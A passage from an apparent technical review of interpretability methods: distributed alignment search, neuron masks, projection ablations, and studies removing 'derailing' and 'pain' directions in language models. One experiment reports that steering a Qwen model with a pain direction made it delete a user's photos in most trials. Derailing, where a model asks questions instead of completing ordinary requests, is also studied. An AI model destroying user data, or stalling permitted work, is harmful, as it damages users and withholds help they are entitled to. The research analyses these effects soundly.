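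In a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, swapping along one DAS direction shifted the log-odds of the answer by 9.95 on average, compared with 3.42 for a linear probe's direction and 2.91 for the mean difference. Selectivity was 2.48 for DAS, 3.79 for the probe and 2.85 for the mean difference. The probe was more selective than DAS in all six models with 160 million parameters or more. DAS even had an effect in a newly initialised model, probably because random weights still produce different states for different inputs, and DAS can find a direction among those differences that pushes the output towards the desired word. A direction found by such a search can even have more effect than swapping the whole state.

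*CausalGym* shows that DAS scores can be inflated, but it did not test neurons, so it does not show that neurons are the better choice. Some of the evidence for directions still holds despite this objection. Both benchmarks test the methods on examples not used in training, which rules out simple memorisation. For the answer position, Mueller and colleagues also limited DAS to 16 directions, while the neuron mask could include any number of coordinates without penalty, so DAS did not score higher there by replacing more of the state.

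Flexibility doesn't guarantee a high score either. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carry in four-digit sums in two versions of one model. The learned subspaces covered about half of the 4,096 dimensions, but swapping them produced the right new answer in only 1.6% and 12.5% of 64 held-out problems. This result and the failure on Gemma 2's carry suggest that DAS can't succeed unless the network already contains structure it can use, at least when the test requires an exact answer on new inputs.

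Better support comes from methods that do not train their directions on swaps. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes hidden states by their local geometry, without using the target concept, and then applies the same kind of mask as MIB. It did better than DAS on cities' continents, and in Llama 3.1 it came within two points of DAS on the remaining tasks. Only its mask is trained on the swaps, so this is evidence that directions off the neuron axes can isolate concepts without DAS's training advantage. Not every set of directions works this well, since masks over principal components and SAE units had the same training and mostly did worse than masks over neurons.

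A mask over randomly rotated axes would be a useful control, but the benchmarks didn't include one. If it matched the neuron mask, the neuron mask's good results would not depend on using neurons as the axes. The benchmarks also mostly tested the residual stream, so they don't show how neurons inside the feed-forward blocks would compare.

### Accuracy and ease of checking

When choosing an edit, the size of DAS's lead matters as much as its cause. On the answer position in Gemma 2, DAS led by 14 points on simple questions and 13 on ARC, which is a lot to give up. On cities it led by 4 to 9 points. A researcher who wants others to check the result might accept that loss and use neurons, which are easier to look up and to compare between studies.

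A learned subspace is harder to inspect than a set of neurons. A subspace with 16 directions in a 4,096-coordinate state is a table of about 65,000 numbers. Its individual directions have no meaning of their own, because rotating them within the subspace changes the table but leaves the edit exactly the same. Comparing two studies therefore requires measuring the overlap between their subspaces.

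A set of neurons is easy to check only if it is small. The masks in RAVEL ranged from about 1% of the coordinates to half of them, and 2,000 neurons are too many to examine one by one. Mueller and colleagues did not penalize mask size, so their scores may depend on sets that large. The most useful comparison would show the accuracy of the best 10, 100 and 1,000 neurons next to that of DAS with the same number of directions. It would be quick to run, since Huang and colleagues needed about 35 seconds per thousand training pairs for a mask and about 50 seconds for DAS with 128 directions.

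## When a learned direction has more effect than the whole state

Swapping one learned direction between two inputs can change a network's output more than swapping the entire hidden state. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, calculate that DAS typically scores two to three times as high as the whole-state swap in *CausalGym*'s published results. Tigges and colleagues found a smaller excess for a sentiment direction, which scored 109.8% at a layer where copying every token's whole state scores exactly 100%. The whole-state swap also copies the component along the direction, so the extra effect can't come from information it missed.

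### How a part can exceed the whole

Let h be the hidden state for one input and s the hidden state for the other. Swapping the whole state changes h by D = s − h. The output is the log-odds of the second input's answer over the first's, and its gradient w gives the rate at which it changes with each coordinate of the state. To first order, a small change v in the state changes the output by w·v.

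The whole-state swap therefore has effect w·D. A swap along a unit direction d changes the state by (d·D)d, so its effect is (w·d)(d·D). For a full set of perpendicular unit directions d₁ to dₙ, the components of D along them add up to D, which gives

w·D = (w·d₁)(d₁·D) + … + (w·dₙ)(dₙ·D).

Each term on the right is the effect of swapping one direction. Swapping one direction has more effect than swapping the whole state exactly when the other terms sum to a negative number, which means that swapping everything else would move the output the other way.

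Suppose w and D are unit vectors with a cosine of 0.2, such as D = (1, 0) and w = (0.2, 0.98). The direction with the largest effect lies halfway between them, at d = (0.775, 0.632).

| Edit | Change in the state | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole state | (1, 0) | 0.2 |
| Swap along D | (1, 0) | 0.2 |
| Swap along w | (0.04, 0.20) | 0.2 |
| Swap along d | (0.6, 0.49) | 0.6 |
| Swap everything except d | (0.4, −0.49) | −0.4 |

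The two inputs do not differ on the second axis, but swapping along d moves the state by 0.49 on that axis, and the output is very sensitive to it. Swapping the rest of the state moves the state back by the same amount. d has three times the effect of D but represents the difference between the inputs less accurately.

For a single pair of inputs, the largest effect of any one direction is ½(w·D + |w||D|), where |w| and |D| are the lengths of w and D. This is more than w·D unless w and D point the same way. Across many pairs, the best shared direction can have less effect than the whole state, because different pairs may need different directions.

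### The same sum for removals and neurons

Projecting out the concept direction c is a swap that sets the component along c to zero instead of to another input's value. Replacing s with the zero vector gives D = −h, so the projection changes the output by −(w·c)(c·h). Zeroing coordinate i changes the output by −wᵢhᵢ, and zeroing a set of coordinates changes it by the sum of these terms.

Take the state h = (3, 1, 2, 2) from the earlier example, and suppose the output is w·h with w = (1, −1, 0.5, 0). The four coordinates contribute 3, −1, 1 and 0, so the output is 3. Setting the whole state to zero lowers the output by 3. Zeroing only the first and third coordinates lowers it by 4, because the second coordinate's negative contribution remains. Projecting out a single direction can lower it by up to about 4.7.

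Neuron ablation can therefore exceed the whole-state effect too, but only if some coordinates have effects opposite to the rest, which is likely in a state with thousands of them. In the example with cosine 0.2, the two coordinates contribute 0.2 and 0, so no set of neurons could exceed the whole-state effect, although a direction that combines both coordinates could. For a single pair of inputs, the best set of neurons never has a larger effect than the best direction. A search over directions can therefore exaggerate an effect more.

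These figures are exact because the example's output is linear. In a deep network, deleting a whole state is too large a change for the first-order formula to predict well.

### A direction through an inactive pathway

When w and D are perpendicular, swapping the whole state has no first-order effect, but by the formula, swapping along a single direction can still have an effect of ½|w||D|. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how such a direction can arise. The direction combines a disconnected direction, along which the state differs between the inputs but has no effect on the output, with a dormant direction, along which the state could affect the output but hardly differs between the inputs.

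Their toy network turns a number x into the hidden state (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third, which equals x. The first coordinate is disconnected, the second is dormant and the third carries the signal. Swapping the component along the direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to length 1, from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which is what a perfect swap would give, even though the third coordinate is unchanged.

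Feed-forward blocks have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, a block computes 3,072 hidden coordinates, and its output matrix reduces them to 768. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activity therefore have no effect on anything later.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in GPT-2 small on a task that MIB also uses, completing sentences about Mary and John. They swapped states between sentences that mention the two names in opposite orders, and used DAS to train one direction that makes the model give the wrong name. They chose the feed-forward block in layer 8 because an earlier analysis had found that it contributes little to the task. For comparison, they trained another direction in the residual stream after the same layer.

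The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removes. At 100% the model has no preference on average, and above 100% it prefers the wrong name. The figures in brackets are the share of answers that changed to the wrong name.

| What they swapped | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% (0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |
| The learned direction | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
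| Its connected part only | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
| Its disconnected part only | 0% (0%) | 13.9% (0.4%) |

Swapping the whole feed-forward block made the model slightly more confident in the right name, while swapping one direction inside it removed nearly half of the preference for that name. Most of that effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part of the direction. Removing the disconnected part of the residual-stream direction made little difference, though there "disconnected" means only that three attention heads known to copy the name do not use that part. The residual-stream direction also had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction those heads' attention was most sensitive to. Makelov and colleagues therefore accept it as a faithful representation of the names' order, even though it too has more effect than the whole state. Having more effect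 than the whole state does not by itself prove that an edit used an inactive pathway.

They also replaced the block's weights with random matrices and still found a direction, with an even stronger effect. Finding such a direction therefore can't depend on anything the block learned. They expect similar directions in most feed-forward blocks that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream.

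Projection can activate a dormant direction in the same way. Suppose a state has a component of 4 along a disconnected direction and 0 along a dormant one. Projecting out the direction halfway between them changes these components to 2 and −2. The output changes because the edit set the dormant component to −2, even though the network did not use the component that the experimenter meant to remove.

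Makelov and colleagues found a related effect in the larger GPT2-XL with an edit of the form x − (v·x)v. This is the formula for projection, except that v need not have length 1. They chose v to imitate a method that changes a single fact by editing a model's weights. In several layers the edit closely reproduced the method's effect, but it almost completely failed when they removed the disconnected part of v. Changing a model's answer about the Eiffel Tower by editing a layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer stored the fact.

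### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a group that includes the developers of DAS, argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that these effects are facts about the geometry of hidden states. They mainly object that comparing a direction with its connected part can lead researchers to reject the right answer.

They use the toy network's third coordinate, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Swapping the third coordinate from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 gives the correct output, 5. Using only the connected part gives 1.8, which is 20% of the intended change, so the test would also classify this direction as illusory.

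The 20% depends on leaving the connected part at its reduced length of 0.45. Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length 1, and the swap then gives the full 5. The illusory direction's connected part lies along the same line, so it also gives 5 after rescaling. In a network with a single output, the test therefore gives the same result for both directions, and the criticism holds on this point. The test can be more informative in GPT-2, where the connected part can point anywhere in a 768-dimensional space.

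Wu and colleagues also question the 46.7%, since the swap changed only 4.2% of the answers. An edit that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half the preference without changing the answer. In Wu and colleagues' replication, editing one direction changed about 4% of answers when done in the feed-forward block and 70% when done in the residual stream. They interpret the 4% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues consider it a substantial effect for a single component, because several components often contribute to the same signal, and three shifts of that size would change the answer.

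Another criticism is that, in the experiments on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Training may simply have found a direction that produces one answer. This criticism doesn't apply to the name task, where they tested the direction on new names and sentence templates.

Both groups therefore agree that the feed-forward block does little in the name task, but they disagree about what it means when a direction in the block changes the model's output. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as evidence of latent causal structure. Makelov and colleagues concede that the block could contain two meaningful subspaces whose effects normally cancel, and that rotating the toy network's axes makes the illusory direction look like the faithful one. But they think exact cancellation is probably uncommon.

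The result with random weights supports their claim about what the network has learned. It does not settle whether some unusual input could activate the same pathway, which would make the pathway relevant to the network's behaviour. But the −8% from the whole block is the more relevant figure for a claim that the network uses a concept on ordinary inputs.

### Changing only the training objective

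Tanyel and Ayvaz tested how much of the excess comes from the way DAS chooses its direction. They used 14 language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, none of them instruction-tuned, and 90 tasks from published sources. The tasks included grammar, sentiment, the name task and attributes of cities.

They began with the last block's output at the last token. Everything that affects the next word passes through this state, so swapping all of it has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. They call this effect T. They then trained single DAS directions from the same random starting points with different objectives. The usual objective, cross-entropy, keeps rewarding a higher probability for the desired answer even after the direction's effect has passed T. Another penalises the squared difference between the direction's effect and T on each pair.

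With cross-entropy, the learned direction had significantly more effect than T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. The median effect ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times T across the models. With the squared-error objective, the median difference from T was 3%, which is expected because that objective trains the effect to be close to T. Both results are possible in the same network, so the size of a learned effect depends heavily on the training objective the experimenter chose.

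The first-order account also predicted how large the excess could get. In tasks with two possible answers, the median angle between the output's gradient and the average change of state was about 80 degrees (cosine 0.18), so the example with cosine 0.2 is close to typical. In 13 of the models, this angle alone predicted the largest possible effect before any training, with a median error of 2% to 6%. The exception was Gemma 2, which limits the size of its output scores, making the approximation less accurate.

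Some of the grammar tasks changed both the noun and whether it was singular or plural, and a second difference like this could work against the target and reduce the effect of the whole-state swap. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt those tasks so that only the number changed, and DAS still exceeded T in all 84 combinations. DAS also exceeded T on RAVEL prompts that it had not seen in training, in 223 of the 224 cases where any single direction could. Testing on new examples exposes a direction that fits only the training examples, but it does not expose an exaggeration that applies equally to every example.

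Earlier in the network, a single token's state at one layer carries only part of the effect, so T is no longer the right comparison. In six models of up to 1 billion parameters, Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS with a whole-state swap at the same place. DAS with cross-entropy had significantly more effect than the whole-state swap at 16,489 of the 18,221 places that the change of input reached. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output although the whole-state swap had no significant positive effect, either alone or combined with a swap of one other part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of T.

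Changing the objective had the same result here. Directions trained with squared error to produce an effect of T still had more effect than the whole-state swap, by a median of 9% of T. When the target was instead the effect of the whole-state swap at that place, the excess mostly disappeared. The average difference between the two classes of states, which needs no training on the output, also had about the same effect as the whole-state swap. But the direction halfway between this difference and the output's gradient had more than twice the effect, also without training. Tilting a direction towards the gradient is therefore enough to produce an excess, and cross-entropy training favours that tilt.

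Much of the learned edits' excess effect inside the network came from changes in attention. A learned edit can make the last token attend more to the edited token, even where the whole-state swap leaves attention unchanged. Holding attention fixed removed 58% of the summed excess but only 10% of the summed effect of the whole-state swaps.

### What happens to the published results

These findings weaken DAS's lead over linear probes and mean differences in *CausalGym*. Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that the benchmark's released code swapped the token positions of the two inputs, which affects 19 of its 29 tasks. Correcting this raised the scores of probes and mean differences on those tasks nearly to the level of the whole-state swap, while DAS stayed above it. The published scores for the simpler methods are therefore probably too low, and much of DAS's remaining lead is effect beyond that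 of the whole-state swap, which cross-entropy rewards.

The sentiment direction that scored 109.8% is a poor example of a learned direction having more effect than the whole state. When Tanyel and Ayvaz retrained it from three random starting points, the average was 114.7%, with an uncertainty range of 85% to 137%. Because that range includes 100%, the direction may have no more effect than the whole state.

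RAVEL and MIB score accuracy, which can hide an excess because a swap that barely produces the right answer counts as much as one that overshoots. The excess still affects their scores for DAS. At the final state, DAS was significantly more accurate than the whole-state swap in about half of the cases where its effect exceeded T. However, both benchmarks also test whether other information stays unchanged, which a whole-state swap is bound to fail, so comparing DAS with that swap can't replace those tests.

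### A check for learned effects

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose three steps for reporting the effect of a learned direction:

1. Swap the whole state at the same place, alone and together with one other part of the sentence, and record the larger effect with its uncertainty.
2. Divide the learned direction's effect by this number. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the choice of direction.
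3. If the whole-state swap has no positive effect, do not treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses that place.

They also recommend repeating the learned edit with attention held fixed. At each place, the check takes at most five runs of the model per pair of test inputs.

The next table shows it applied to the film review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", which they swapped with a negative version in a Qwen model with 500 million parameters. All effects are given as multiples of T.

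| Place | Whole state | DAS direction | DAS direction, attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Last token, final state | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

DAS alone ranks "cherished" at layer 10 as more important than "sweet" at either layer, but swapping the whole state reverses that ranking. Nearly all of the DAS effect at "cherished" depends on a change in attention.

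Passing the whole-state comparison doesn't prove that a direction represents the concept. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, the illusory direction has the same effect as the whole state, so its ratio is 1. The comparison and the test for a disconnected part therefore address different errors.

### What a removal experiment has to report

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested only swaps, and they say that their numbers do not apply to ablation. The additivity argument still holds for ablation to first order, but ablation needs a different comparison because deleting the whole state also deletes everything unrelated to the concept. This will usually do great damage whether or not the network uses the concept.

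A better comparison uses matched inputs that differ only in the concept, such as two biographies that are identical except for the person's gender. At the place where the removal happens, the experimenter swaps the whole state between the two inputs, then swaps only the component along the direction to be removed, and reports both effects beside that of the projection. If the projection changes the prediction but the whole-state swap does not, the removal is not evidence that the network passes gender to its output through that place. If the projection has a large effect but the swap along the direction has little, the projection may have removed something that both biographies share.

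The experimenter should also report how they chose the direction. INLP and LEACE compute it from the hidden states and labels, without using the model's output, so they do not search for the most damaging edit. Training a direction or a neuron mask to change the model's behaviour does search for such an edit, so a large effect on behaviour from either one means little without the whole-state comparison. Inside a feed-forward block, the experimenter should also repeat the projection with only the connected part of the direction, rescaled to length 1. If the effect then disappears, it depended on a part of the state that could not have influenced the output before the edit.

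## Removing one behaviour's direction throughout a language model

Researchers also use projection to stop a language model from behaving in a particular way, such as asking for clarification instead of answering. They project the same learned direction out at every layer, whereas concept scrubbing fits a new edit for each layer. Because the direction is the same throughout, they can build the removal into the weights instead of editing each state.

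### Why one layer may not be enough

After a projection, the next block reads a state with no component along the direction c. But the output that block adds to the residual stream may have a component along c. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) notes that lasting removal therefore requires projecting every later state too.

In the earlier example with four coordinates, projecting c = (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) out of the state leaves (0.6, −0.8, 2, 2). If the next block adds (2, 1, 0, 1), the state becomes (2.6, 0.2, 2, 3), which has a component of 2.2 along c. The block can compute an output with a component along c from any information in the state that correlates with the concept.

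*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) found signs that a language model can rebuild a direction after it is removed. The paper tested Ouro, which runs the same blocks several times in a row. Removing one concept's direction during the second loop alone left all 42 tested answers intact, while removing a subspace of ten directions left only 6 intact. The paper concludes that later loops can restore a single missing direction but not the wider subspace. Removing ten directions is also a larger edit, so general damage may explain some of the lost answers.

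### Projecting the weights instead of the states

Let x₀ be a token's embedding, and count attention and feed-forward blocks separately. Block j computes a list of numbers tⱼ, multiplies it by an output matrix Wⱼ, and adds the result to the stream along with a constant bias bⱼ:

xⱼ = xⱼ₋₁ + Wⱼtⱼ + bⱼ.

Write P = I − ccᵀ for the projection that removes c. Projecting after every write gives x′₀ = Px₀ and then

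x′ⱼ = P(x′ⱼ₋₁ + Wⱼtⱼ + bⱼ).

The previous state x′ⱼ₋₁ has no component along c, so projecting it again changes nothing, and the formula becomes

x′ⱼ = x′ⱼ₋₁ + (PWⱼ)tⱼ + Pbⱼ.

This formula also describes a network without projections whose blocks each have the output matrix PWⱼ and the bias Pbⱼ. If that network's embeddings are Px₀, the two networks start with the same stream. If the streams agree at every token before a block, the block computes the same tⱼ in both networks, so the streams also agree after it. By induction, the two networks have identical states throughout and produce identical outputs. The proof works for any direction, and for a subspace with P = I − UUᵀ.

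In the example, projecting the block's output (2, 1, 0, 1) gives (0.24, −0.32, 0, 1). Adding this to (0.6, −0.8, 2, 2) gives (0.84, −1.12, 2, 3), the same result as adding the original output and then projecting the sum.

The two edits match only under these conditions:

- The weight edit covers everything that writes to the stream: token embeddings, any position embeddings added to them, the output matrices of attention and feed-forward blocks, and their biases. A single missed bias would add the same component along c to every state. Many recent models have no biases there, which is why descriptions of the edit often leave them out.
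- The run-time projection follows every write. Each layer's attention block writes to the stream before its feed-forward block reads from it, so projecting only at the end of the layer is a weaker edit. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), which tests a direction for giving in, projects at each layer's input, between its two blocks and at its output.
- The direction is the same at every layer. If layer 5 had its own direction, editing only its matrices would leave whatever earlier blocks had written along that direction. Projecting the span of all the directions out everywhere solves this, but it is a larger edit.
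- The stream is a plain sum. Some models rescale the coordinates of a block's output before adding it, and BERT rescales the stream itself after each addition. Both steps can turn a projected vector back towards c.
- The matrix that converts the final state into word scores stays unedited. Some models reuse the embedding matrix for this, so the edit needs a separate copy.

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves the equivalence for a single component and checks it in five small transformers. Output scores under the two edits differed by at most 0.000008, while typical scores were between 4 and 8. When Khemais estimated the removed subspace from different data for one edit, the difference reached 6.6. Agreement between the edits therefore confirms that they remove the same subspace, but doesn't establish that it was the right one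 to remove.

The equivalence also holds only while the weights stay fixed, because further training can give an edited matrix a new component along c. A run-time projection would keep removing that component.

### Deleting a coordinate from the weights

If c is the axis of coordinate i, PW is W with row i set to zero. Row i determines how much W adds to that coordinate, so switching off a coordinate of the residual stream throughout the network means zeroing row i of every output matrix and entry i of every bias and embedding. Holding the coordinate at its mean instead takes the same changes, except that entry i of every token embedding is set to the mean.

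Switching off a neuron in a feed-forward block deletes a column of the block's output matrix. This removes everything the neuron writes to the residual stream, including parts unrelated to the concept, but other neurons can still write along the concept direction c. Zeroing the same row in every matrix that writes to the stream stops all components from writing to one coordinate. Projecting c out of those matrices does the same for a direction that is not an axis.

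### Removing derailing from Llama

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that refusal in chat models depends on one direction, and later work found several. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) looked for a direction behind a different behaviour, called derailing. A response derails if it does not clearly comply, refuse or offer an alternative, for example because it asks for clarification or goes off task. Nearly all derailing responses asked a question.

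The prompts were everyday requests with a mild conflict of values, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 derailed on 42 of 100 prompts and complied with nearly all the others. A panel of language models labelled the responses.

Jalal-Kamali recorded Llama's hidden state at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything. A linear probe on these states predicted derailing with a balanced accuracy of up to 87%, where chance is 50%. A probe on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, which had not written the responses, reached 72% on the same prompts. The larger model's probe was therefore probably detecting, in part, how ambiguous the prompts were.

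The direction to remove was the mean state for derailed responses minus the mean state for other responses, both taken at layer 40 of 80. Adding this direction to the residual stream at layer 40 raised the derailing rate from 40% to 86%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to zero. Both changes were large, about as long as a typical state at that layer. These results show that the direction can control the behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on it.

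To test that, Jalal-Kamali projected the direction out at all 80 layers, because later layers could have restored it after a single projection. Jalal-Kamali estimated the direction from half of the prompts and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves.

| | First test half | Second test half |
|---|---|---|
| Derailed, no edit | 21 of 50 | 23 of 50 |
| Derailed, random direction removed | 19 of 50 | 23 of 50 |
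| Derailed, learned direction removed | 9 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Stopped derailing after the learned edit | 14 | 18 |
| Started derailing after the learned edit | 2 | 0 |

Because the same prompts were run on every version of the model, Jalal-Kamali used McNemar's exact test, which counts only the prompts whose label changed. If the edit had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way. In the first half, 14 of 16 changes were away from derailing, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 0.4% of the time. In the second half, all 18 changes went the same way, which would happen by chance less than once in 100,000 trials. The random edit changed four labels in the first half, three one way and one the other, and none in the second.

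This is good evidence that removing the direction reduces derailing. As in concept scrubbing, the random control is less informative because a random direction probably carries much less of the state. Removing the random direction left 8 and 6 responses in the two halves word for word the same, whereas removing the learned direction changed every response. Jalal-Kamali also reports no tests of the edited model on unrelated tasks, so we don't know whether the edit harms its other abilities. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* adds a useful control by removing a direction that had failed its validity checks, to see whether the edit disturbs a model more generally.

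### Why some derailed answers survived

Derailing persisted on 9 and 5 prompts. Jalal-Kamali concludes that the direction accounts for most of the behaviour but not all of it. Errors in estimating the direction could also explain part of the remainder.

The directions learned from the two halves had a cosine of 0.82. If their errors are independent, each has a cosine of about 0.91 (the square root of 0.82) with the shared direction they approximate. Projecting out one estimate then leaves 42% of the shared direction's length, and a later layer that reads along the shared direction still receives 18% of the signal. The experiment also removed the layer 40 direction at every layer, although the best direction may differ between layers.

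Learning the direction in a different way might not have helped. Jalal-Kamali also tried a ridge-regularised direction, learned by a regression that penalises large weights. It separated the test prompts about equally well, but the directions learned from the two halves had a cosine of only 0.29.

The model may also have kept the distinction in a form that the projection did not remove. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) removed the direction that a probe had found, then trained a new probe on the edited states. The new probe regained the original accuracy in every case tested. Jiang argues that a drop in performance, whether large or close to zero, then can't show whether the model needed the information, because the edit never removed it from the layer. When Jiang used iterative nullspace projection (INLP) and compared it with random subspaces of the same size, most of the task performance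 turned out to depend on representations that had looked irrelevant.

The fall in derailing shows that the model's behaviour depends on this component of the state. Jalal-Kamali did not train a new probe after the removal, so we don't know whether the edit also erased the model's information about when to derail.

### A direction for pain

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, also removed one direction throughout the network, but this had almost no visible effect. They learned the direction in 25 models with 2 to 72 billion parameters by comparing sentences about painful situations with controls, such as sentences about fear or painless bodily sensations. The paper leaves open whether the models feel anything.

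Adding the pain direction had strong effects. In one experiment, a fine-tuned Qwen model with 32 billion parameters had to choose between a button that deleted the user's photos and one that did nothing. It chose to delete the photos in 75% of trials with the pain direction added, 13% with a random direction of the same length added and 0% with no edit.

For the main removal test, Tagliabue and colleagues projected the pain direction out of the embeddings and the output matrices of all attention and feed-forward blocks. They also tried projecting it out at run time at one layer, groups of layers and every layer, on the final token or on all tokens. In another test, they combined the pain directions from several layers into a subspace and removed it from the weights.

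To check each edit, they measured how much of the state still lay along the removed direction at every layer while the model wrote. The single-direction weight edit reduced this component to zero at every layer, and the subspace edit brought it close to zero. The run-time projections left more of it. For example, when each layer had its own direction, the component fell by only about 40%, because the direction removed was different from the direction measured. A cosine of 0.63 between the two directions would produce a 40% drop for a state lying exactly along the measured direction.

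Projecting the same direction out after every write should have matched the weight edit exactly, by the equivalence proved above. A remaining component therefore suggests that the directions differed, a write was missed or the code contained an error. Tagliabue and colleagues trust the weight edits more for this reason, and acknowledge that problems in their implementation could explain some of the other null results. Even if the measured component is zero, a new probe might still detect the concept, as in Jiang's experiments.

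The edited models were tested on 100 conversations in which a user insults the model, rejects its work or otherwise treats it badly. In 24 of the 25 models, none of the edits noticeably changed the responses. The exception was the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. After two versions of the pain direction were removed together, it treated the hostility as a joke in 26 of the 100 conversations. It did so in none before the edit, and in none after a fear, negative-emotion or random direction was removed.

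The null result gives little evidence about whether the other 24 models use the direction, because they expressed no distress before the edit. They mostly agreed with the user or explained that AI has no feelings. Llama, by contrast, derailed on more than 40% of prompts, so a successful removal could lower its rate. McNemar's test needs at least six changes to reach the usual 5% threshold, even when they all go the same way, so a behaviour that occurs fewer than six times before the edit can't show a significant decrease.

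The button task has the same limitation. Without the added direction, the model never chose to delete the photos, even after hostile conversations. A more informative removal experiment would start with situations where the unedited models express distress. Tagliabue and colleagues also point out that a pain direction could affect behaviour in ways that do not show in the text, which their removal test would miss.

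### When a small removal makes a behaviour collapse

Khemais's theory describes when removing a small part of a network makes it treat two kinds of input alike. In the test task, a transformer reads a list of keys and values, then a marker and a token, and must output the right value. After marker A the token is the key, while after marker B it is a coded key that the network must decode first. A network that has collapsed in this way ignores the marker and decodes either every token or none.

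Suppose the network takes a token as it is when a score is positive and decodes it when the score is negative. In the simplified model, this score is the sum of contributions from the network's components. Let gₐ > 0 and g_b < 0 be the scores for two prompts that need the same answer but have different markers. Removing some components subtracts qₐ from the first score and q_b from the second, leaving gₐ − qₐ and g_b − q_b.

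These two scores are equal exactly when qₐ − q_b = gₐ − g_b, meaning the removed part accounts for the entire difference between the prompts' original scores. Their shared value is then the midpoint of the original scores minus the average of qₐ and q_b. By Khemais's theorem, both scores equal the midpoint if and only if the removed part accounts for the entire difference and its average over the two prompts is zero. The table shows possible outcomes for original scores of 5 and −3, whose midpoint is 1.

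| Removed from each score (A, B) | Scores afterwards (A, B) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4, −4 | 1, 1 | Takes both tokens as they are |
| 7, −1 | −2, −2 | Decodes both tokens |
| 4, −1 | 1, −2 | Still treats each token correctly |

The first two removals each erase the whole difference of 8, but they lead to opposite errors because their averages differ. The third erases only 5, and the remaining difference of 3 is enough to keep both decisions correct.

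Exact equality never occurs in practice, so Khemais also derives a margin of error. Both scores have the same sign as the midpoint whenever the midpoint's size exceeds the size of the average removed plus half the size of the remaining difference.

The theory describes deleting the contributions of chosen components, whereas projecting out a direction everywhere also removes part of the output of every other component that writes along that direction. But if the score is approximately linear in the state, w·h, the same arithmetic applies with q = (w·c)(c·h), the amount by which a projection lowers the score. Projecting out a direction that misses part of the difference between derailing and answering would then leave some derailed answers, as in Llama. If the average state has a large component along the direction, removing it also shifts the state for every prompt the same way.

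Khemais tested only small transformers trained from scratch on synthetic tasks of this kind. Across 39 combinations of network and removed components, the margin of error guaranteed a collapse for only 10% of prompt pairs, while 44.5% collapsed in the predicted direction. The guarantee covers so few pairs because the midpoint of a positive and a negative score is usually small.

Removing part of a single attention head made one of the networks decode tokens unnecessarily on 93% of prompts with marker A. Also removing part of the same layer's feed-forward block corrected this error but made the network fail to decode on 98% of prompts with marker B. Enlarging a removal can therefore replace one error with its opposite instead of making the removal more complete.

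The theory also explains how swapping a component can have a large effect when ablating it has a small one. A swap changes the score by the difference between the component's contributions on the two inputs, while ablation changes it by the component's contribution on one input. If several components each contribute enough to change the decision, swapping any one of them can change it, but removing one leaves the others in place. In one network, swapping the output of a feed-forward block changed 85% of answers, but 57% were still correct after ablating the weights that produce that output.

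The simplified model assumes that removing one component leaves the others' contributions unchanged. In a real transformer, later blocks respond to the edited state. The more their response changed the score, the less often the theory predicted the edited network's answers (rank correlation −0.83). Khemais first found what looked like a clear threshold for when the theory works, but withdraws it in the paper because it failed on new combinations.

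A companion paper, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026), extends the tests to a circuit in a pretrained model. It also measures how removals in different layers of the synthetic networks interact. The cross-layer part of the interaction had a median size of 0.59 on the output score's scale, about twice the median for the total interaction (0.30), because effects within and across layers often partly cancelled.

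## Damage to ordinary text when the direction overlaps the average state

Projecting out a concept direction removes a state's component along that direction, measured from the origin, where every coordinate is zero. The average hidden state is often far from the origin, as *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) points out. If the concept direction overlaps the average state, even states without the concept have a large component along it, and projection removes that component from all of them.

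Researchers who compare directions already allow for overlap with the average state. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) first subtracts an average over 100 baseline words, because a component common to all words would otherwise dominate the cosines. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) also centres the states before computing any of its measures.

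### A shift in every state

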